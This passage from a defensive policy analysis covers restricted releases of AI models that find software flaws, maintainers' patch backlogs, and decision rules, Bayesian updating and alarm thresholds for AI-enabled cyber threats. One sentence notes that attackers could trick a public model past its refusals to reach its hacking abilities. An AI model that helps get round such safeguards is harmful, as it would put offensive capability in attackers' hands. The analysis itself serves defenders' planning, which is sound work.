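|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
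| Without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the remaining reports, even if no more arrived. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken and Anthropic may miss unannounced patches. But users may not install a patch after it is released.

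More time would not remove this obstacle, because the maintainers are often volunteers and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 100 a day, using a publicly available model. Anthropic does not give the number of customers or the severity of the flaws, so the rates are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that defenders needed more people to make repairs more than they needed access to a restricted model.

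An outside critique, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is harsher. It counts only 217 fixes, because it uses the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list. It also found that attackers had exploited just two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the figure would be the same if the programme had worked and defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers found them. VulnCheck's evidence on duplicates is more worrying. Anthropic has marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, and VulnCheck had warned that others would find the same flaws while the reports waited. If other researchers can find these flaws, attackers may be able to as well.

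The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding the model gained defenders very little, because attackers could get the same results elsewhere. Mozilla's results and AISI's tests suggest it was a real advance, but Anthropic has withheld many of the details that would settle the matter. It says publishing them would expose users whose software still lacks a patch.

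OpenAI chose a narrower restriction for GPT-6 Astra in September. It released the model but kept its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. This lets ordinary users benefit from the model, but it gives defenders extra time only as long as the refusals hold. Attackers had to steal Mythos Preview or break into a partner's account to use it, but they can try to get Astra's abilities by tricking the public version. The available evidence of what defenders repaired comes from Mythos Preview, so it isn't enough to tell which approach works better.

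Both restrictions also kept out most defenders. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced cyber tools, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations. Fixing widely used software protects many of those without access, if they install the updates.

In October, a wave of serious flaws in widely used software became public. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes this "Black October" as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Lambert also thinks the strain on emergency responders may show that the system is working. The timing fits the idea that defenders' buffer ran out in August with GLM-5.3, but the wave could also have come from defenders searching harder and disclosing more flaws.

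### What delay is worth under each growth pattern

If a threat grows linearly, delaying its start reduces later attacks only by a fixed amount. For example, if the number of attacks per year rises by 50 each year, a four-month delay means about 17 fewer attacks a year at any later date. That reduction may not justify keeping a useful model from legitimate users.

When a threat grows exponentially, the value of a delay depends mostly on whether defenders use the time to slow the growth. Suppose a threat starts at 100 attacks a year and doubles every 12 months, and defenders need four months to install measures that lengthen the doubling time to 18 months.

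| Policy | Yearly rate of attacks after three years |
|---|---|
| No delay and no new measures | 800 |
| Four-month delay only | 635 |
| New measures only | 432 |
| Both | 343 |

The delay lowers the rate by about a fifth with or without the new measures, while the measures lower it by almost half. A delay therefore helps far more if it leads defenders to adopt measures they otherwise would not than if they only wait.

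With iterative growth, attackers can keep testing with the models they already have while access to a new one is restricted. At a 10% gain per monthly cycle, the threat grows by 46% during a four-month delay. If the restricted model would have raised the monthly gain to 15%, the threat would have grown by 75% over the same period, so the delay slows the threat's growth unless attackers can get the same gain from another developer's model. Defenders can make better use of the delay by running their own tests with the restricted model, as Mozilla did.

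Delaying a release is most valuable just before a jump in attacks. If a release would raise attacks from 100 to 2,000 a year, holding it back for four months prevents about 630 attacks, even if defenders do nothing in that time. But the developer has to recognise the danger before release. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview because its hacking ability showed up in tests. A model whose danger appeared only after thousands of people had experimented with it would pass the same tests and be released. Delay also wouldn't help if the jump came from better software built around an open-weight model that was already available.

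## Choosing defences when the growth pattern is unknown

Each growth pattern favours a different defence, but defenders have to commit money before they know which pattern a threat will follow. For example, after three years, the invented threat that starts at 100 attacks a year reaches 250 attacks a year under linear growth, 800 under exponential growth, 3,091 under iterative growth with monthly cycles, and 2,000 after a jump.

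Suppose three defences cost the same and the defender can afford only one. Defence A, perhaps a fixed team of investigators, stops 150 attacks a year. Defence B slows attackers down, so that doubling takes 24 months instead of 12 and a test cycle takes three months instead of one. Defence C, such as backups and rehearsed recovery, halves the damage of every attack. The table shows the yearly harm that remains after three years, counting an attack that does half the usual damage as half an attack.

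| Defence | Linear | Exponential | Iterative | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 800 | 3,091 | 2,000 |
| A: stops 150 attacks | 100 | 650 | 2,941 | 1,850 |
| B: slows growth | 250 | 283 | 314 | 2,000 |
| C: halves damage | 125 | 400 | 1,545 | 1,000 |

Defence A is best if growth is linear, B if it is exponential or iterative, and C if the threat jumps. A stops 150 attacks, which is most of a small threat but a tiny fraction of a large one. B does nothing against linear growth or a jump, because neither depends on doublings or test cycles.

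### Two rules that need no probabilities

Decision theorists begin by discarding dominated options, meaning those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. For example, A dominates a defence that costs the same but stops only 100 attacks. A, B and C all remain, since each is best under at least one pattern. Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost everyone accepts discarding dominated options, but there is no single best way to choose among the rest.

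One approach is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule the statistician Abraham Wald studied. The worst outcomes are 2,941 for A, 2,000 for B and 1,545 for C, so a defender who follows this rule chooses C.

Leonard Savage, another statistician, criticised Wald's rule in 1951 for considering only the worst cases. He proposed comparing regret, which is how much worse an option is than the best option for the pattern that occurs. If the threat jumps, for instance, B leaves 2,000 and C would have left 1,000, so the regret of choosing B is 1,000.

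| Defence | Linear | Exponential | Iterative | Jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 367 | 2,627 | 850 | 2,627 |
| B | 150 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 25 | 117 | 1,231 | 0 | 1,231 |

A defender who wants to minimise their maximum regret chooses B. Climate economists use this rule when they cannot agree on how likely their models are to be right. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes it as less conservative than the worst-outcome rule, and *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to policies across 100 different model structures.

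According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases. Here, the rules disagree only if attacks jump to between about 1,545 and 2,460, and nobody could predict the size of the jump that precisely. Under both rules, the defender would choose B if attacks jumped only to 1,500 and C if they jumped to 2,500. The period also matters, because if the defender adds up harm over all three years, the worst totals are nearly equal, at about 1,250 for B and 1,300 for C.

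Oddly, adding an option that the defender would reject can also change which of the other options the regret rule recommends. Suppose the defender could buy a fourth defence that leaves only 500 after a jump but does nothing under the other patterns. Its largest regret would be 2,777, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it would raise B's regret after a jump to 1,500, and C would become the recommended choice. The worst-outcome rule avoids this problem but ignores almost everything else in the table, including how well B does against iterative growth.

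Dominitz and Manski put more weight on which possibilities the decision-maker considers than on the choice between the rules, and they do not call either rule the right one. Both rules favour B if the defender dismisses a jump, and C if the defender dismisses rapid iteration instead. Manski calls strong beliefs without a credible basis "incredible certitude", and a short, quiet record would be a poor basis for dismissing either pattern.

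### Probabilities, costs and combinations

If all four patterns are equally likely, B leaves the least harm on average (712), slightly less than C (768) and much less than A (1,385). C becomes better than B once the chance of a jump exceeds about 29%, if the other three patterns remain equally likely. A is best only if the defender is at least 97% sure that growth is linear. Dominitz and Manski object that decision-makers often have little basis for such probabilities. Break-even points partly address this objection, because a defender who cannot estimate the chance of a jump may still be able to judge whether it is above or below 29%.

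A difference in cost between the defences can easily reverse such a close result. With equal probabilities, B leaves 56 fewer attacks a year than C. If each attack costs the victim $10,000, B is the better purchase only if it costs at most about $560,000 a year more than C.

Combining defences does more to reduce the danger of guessing wrong. With twice the budget, the defender could buy both B and C, leaving 125, 141, 157 or 1,000. Even with the original budget, splitting the money may be better. Suppose half the spending on each defence has half the effect, so that doubling takes 18 months, a test cycle takes two months and each attack does 25% less damage.

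| Spending | Linear | Exponential | Iterative | Jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on B | 250 | 283 | 314 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All on C | 125 | 400 | 1,545 | 1,000 | 1,231 |
| Half on each | 188 | 300 | 417 | 1,500 | 500 |

The split has a slightly better worst outcome than C and half the maximum regret of B. With equal probabilities, it also has the lowest average, at about 601. But some defences are useless when half finished. For example, a hospital that backs up its patient records but not the software that reads them may be unable to treat anyone.

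### Signs that separate the patterns

Losses that rise by the same amount each year suggest linear growth, while losses that rise by the same percentage suggest exponential growth. Losses that Americans report to the FBI allow a rough test. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) reports a 33% rise in 2024, which implies losses of about $12.5 billion in 2023. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) gives $20.9 billion for 2025, a rise of 26%. The two yearly increases are nearly equal, at $4.1 billion and $4.3 billion, whereas a second rise of 33% would have brought the total to $22.1 billion.

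The series therefore looks more linear than exponential, but two increases are too few to be sure, and most of these losses may have nothing to do with AI. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the FBI linked $893 million of the 2025 losses to AI, about 4% of the total. The FBI did not track AI-linked losses in 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare this with.

Counts of phishing attacks show how misleading a few regular quarters can be. They come from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry coalition.

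| Quarter | Attacks | Change | Ratio to previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 877,536 | | |
| Q3 2024 | 932,923 | +55,387 | 1.06 |
| Q4 2024 | 989,123 | +56,200 | 1.06 |
| Q1 2025 | 1,003,924 | +14,801 | 1.01 |
| Q2 2025 | 1,130,393 | +126,469 | 1.13 |
| Q3 2025 | 892,494 | −237,899 | 0.79 |
| Q4 2025 | 853,244 | −39,250 | 0.96 |
| Q1 2026 | 971,181 | +117,937 | 1.14 |

At the end of 2024 both the changes and the ratios were almost constant, so either pattern would have fitted. Growth then nearly stopped (APWG, *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2025*, 2025). It picked up again in the next quarter (APWG, *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2025*, 2025), before the count fell sharply. Part of the fall may come from poorer reporting, because email systems were preventing users from forwarding suspicious messages to APWG (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th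 Quarter 2025*). Attacks then rose again (APWG, *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2026*, 2026), and the next quarter included the highest monthly total since April 2023 (APWG, *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026*, 2026).

The choice of dates can also create a trend. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* cites a 311% rise between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025 as a possible cause for concern. But the second quarter of 2025 was a peak. Ending the comparison two quarters later would have given a 211% rise, and starting it in the second quarter of 2023, when APWG counted 1.28 million attacks, would have shown a fall.

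Even the much more regular data on AI models' time horizons fit several patterns. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to these data about equally well. On the exponential curve, models reach a one-month horizon at the 50% success rate in about September 2028. On one accelerating curve, they reach it in November 2027, and on the curve that levels off, they almost never do. METR (2026) agrees that there is little data on how far future growth might exceed an exponential.

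An apparent jump in these data may also come from the measuring scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A defender who sees a sudden rise in a test score should check whether the test has a similar range over which difficulty barely increases.

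Because totals rarely identify the growth pattern, defenders also need to observe what drives the growth. Iterative growth depends on the length of attackers' test cycles, which investigators can estimate from the dates on successive versions of an attacker's tools. Defenders can also test for iterative growth by deliberately lengthening the cycle. If growth is iterative and the cycle goes from one month to three, then after six months attacks will be running at 121 a year instead of 177. If the rate still reaches 177, something else is driving the growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes a related point about self-improving AI systems. In its more general models, returns over a finite period cannot show whether growth will explode, so it recommends also asking how far and how quickly the cycle can shorten.

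The number of unsolved steps gives some warning of a jump. On the 32-step network exercise, Anterola and colleagues report that the average number of steps completed rose from 11 for a November 2025 model to 16 for a February 2026 model, two months before any model finished. But the average doesn't show which steps block a complete attack. If no model can do step 30, improvement on the other 31 will not produce one. Defenders should also track which steps no model has ever completed, because when only one remains, a single new skill could make the whole attack possible.

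Finally, defenders can check whether the number of attacks grows with the number of attackers or with the computing power available to them. Suppose 50 groups make 1,000 attempts one year, and the total rises to 2,000 the next. If there are now 100 groups, the growth came from new attackers and will probably slow when recruits run short. If there are still 50 groups, each is making twice as many attempts on average, perhaps because AI agents do more of the work. In that case, attacks could keep multiplying for as long as computing gets cheaper. Investigators often cannot tell how many groups are behind a set of attacks, so this is easier to check for campaigns they have studied closely.

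### Updating a risk estimate

No single sign is decisive, so defenders need a way to combine several. *Toward Risk Thresholds*, which the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley published in January 2026, proposes Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows from each quantity to those it affects. For each quantity, the network includes the probability of each possible state, given the states of the quantities that affect it.

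The paper applies the method to phishing. It splits the threat into realistic content, personal targeting, automated infrastructure and the volume of attacks, and looks for evidence on defences against each. In its diagram, AI's skill with language and the quality of email filters both affect the probability that an employee opens a malicious message. A study that the paper cites suggests why the diagram should include both factors. In the study, 54% of people clicked on links in AI-written messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing, and an AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages. If the 54% and 97.25% figures held in practice, about 1.5% of AI-written messages would get past the filter and persuade someone to click.

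Splitting a threat this way also keeps analysts from focusing only on one dramatic scenario. Better-written messages can contribute to password theft, invoice fraud and ransomware, so an improvement in writing quality raises the estimated risk of all three.

When new evidence arrives, the network updates the probabilities. Suppose a defender puts the chance of a jump within three years at 15%. A new model then completes a test attack that no earlier model could finish. The defender thinks such a result has a 60% chance of appearing if a jump is coming and a 20% chance if not. The new probability of a jump is

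**(0.15 × 0.60) / (0.15 × 0.60 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 35%**

If the other three patterns remain equally likely, this update changes the best defence from B to C. B leaves less harm on average when the probability of a jump is 15%, but the probability is now 35%, above the break-even point of 29%. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the same result would be without a jump. If that chance were 50%, the probability of a jump would rise only to about 17%, and B would still be the better choice.

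A second test with the same probabilities would raise the estimate from 35% to 61%, but only if it provided independent evidence. Murray and colleagues use Bayesian networks partly because these can represent dependence between pieces of evidence. When two hacking tests measure much the same skill, an analyst can make both results depend on one underlying quantity, so the second result changes the estimate less. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses such networks for its nine attack scenarios. It also compares the harm expected if attackers use today's best AI with the harm expected if they use a hypothetical model that gets top marks on every test in the network. This gives defenders a rough idea of the danger before such a model exists.

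The method organises judgement but still needs evidence. *Toward Risk Thresholds* acknowledges that there is no standard way to turn test results into probabilities and no data set for checking those probabilities. Security companies may exaggerate phishing in their reports to sell products, and a network built on those reports would have the same bias. The network's structure also needs regular review, because the network cannot assign a probability to a route of attack that nobody has included.

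### Thresholds that trigger defences

The hospital in the earlier examples might agree in advance to increase monitoring when its estimated chance of a jump reaches 10% and to pay for extra recovery capacity at 29%. Measures that are cheap and easy to reverse can have low thresholds, since a false alarm does little harm. The Berkeley paper favours probabilities over yes-or-no limits, under which a model just below the line counts as safe.

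Anterola and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no trigger at the lowest level because companies would find it harder to dispute. This trigger would require extra safeguards once a model's rate of completing the 32-step exercise is distinguishable from zero. Higher triggers would cover models that find new flaws on their own or break into well-defended targets. Testers would have to fix the number of attempts, the software around the model and the token limit in advance. Otherwise a developer could avoid the trigger by allowing too few tokens, or a tester could keep adding attempts until one succeeded.

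The lowest trigger requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from setting it off. However, with the type of interval used, a single completion meets that condition. A stricter rule might require the lower end of a 95% interval to exceed 5%, which takes three completions in ten attempts. The table compares the two rules.

| Model's true completion rate | Chance of an alarm if one completion is enough | Chance of an alarm if three are needed |
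|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% |
| 60% | Over 99% | 99% |

The stricter rule almost eliminates alarms about models that hardly ever succeed, but it misses two-thirds of models that succeed a fifth of the time. More attempts would reduce both kinds of error but cost more. Until testers can afford more attempts, the looser rule is suitable for cheap precautions, but expensive ones warrant the stricter rule.

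### False alarms, missed jumps and slow defences

If jumps are rare, most alarms will be false even when the warning system is good. Suppose 5% of quarters are followed by a jump, and the system catches 80% of jumps but gives a false alarm in 10% of the other quarters. Over 100 quarters, the defender can expect four correct alarms, one missed jump and between nine and ten false alarms. If each response costs $200,000 and prevents $10 million of harm when the alarm is correct, the responses cost about $2.7 million in total and prevent $40 million of harm. The system is well worth having, although about 70% of its alarms are false. Managers should know this in advance, or they may switch the system off after a few false alarms.

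The missed jump is a harder problem. *Early warning of critical transitions* (2026), a mathematical study, examines how to tell from noisy data whether a system is approaching a gradual change or an abrupt one, and finds that this gets easier the longer the system is observed. A defender facing a new kind of attack has only a short record, and a jump caused by one unexpected discovery may give no warning. Some of the budget therefore has to go to defences such as C that are already working when the jump comes.

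Even a correct alarm may come too late. Suppose a defence takes nine months to build and has to be ready before attacks reach 400 a year. The alarm has to go off at least nine months before then, and the annual number of attacks that should set it off depends on the growth pattern.

| Growth pattern | Level at which to start building |
|---|---|
| Linear | 363 attacks a year |
| Exponential | 238 attacks a year |
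| Iterative, monthly cycles | 170 attacks a year |
| Jump from 100 to 2,000 | No level gives enough warning |

A defender who does not know the pattern could start at 170 to be safe. But if growth turned out to be linear, the defence would be ready almost four years before it was needed. Paying for it in the meantime might be wasteful, particularly if it became outdated.

A defender can reduce this waste by doing the slow parts of the defence first. If buying equipment and agreeing contracts takes seven of the nine months, the defender can do both now and leave only two months of installation and training for after the alarm. The defender could then set the trigger as high as 331 attacks a year under iterative growth, or 356 under exponential growth. Against a jump, even two months may be too long, so this preparation would help only if the defender also had a temporary measure ready, such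 as disconnecting the most exposed systems until installation is complete.
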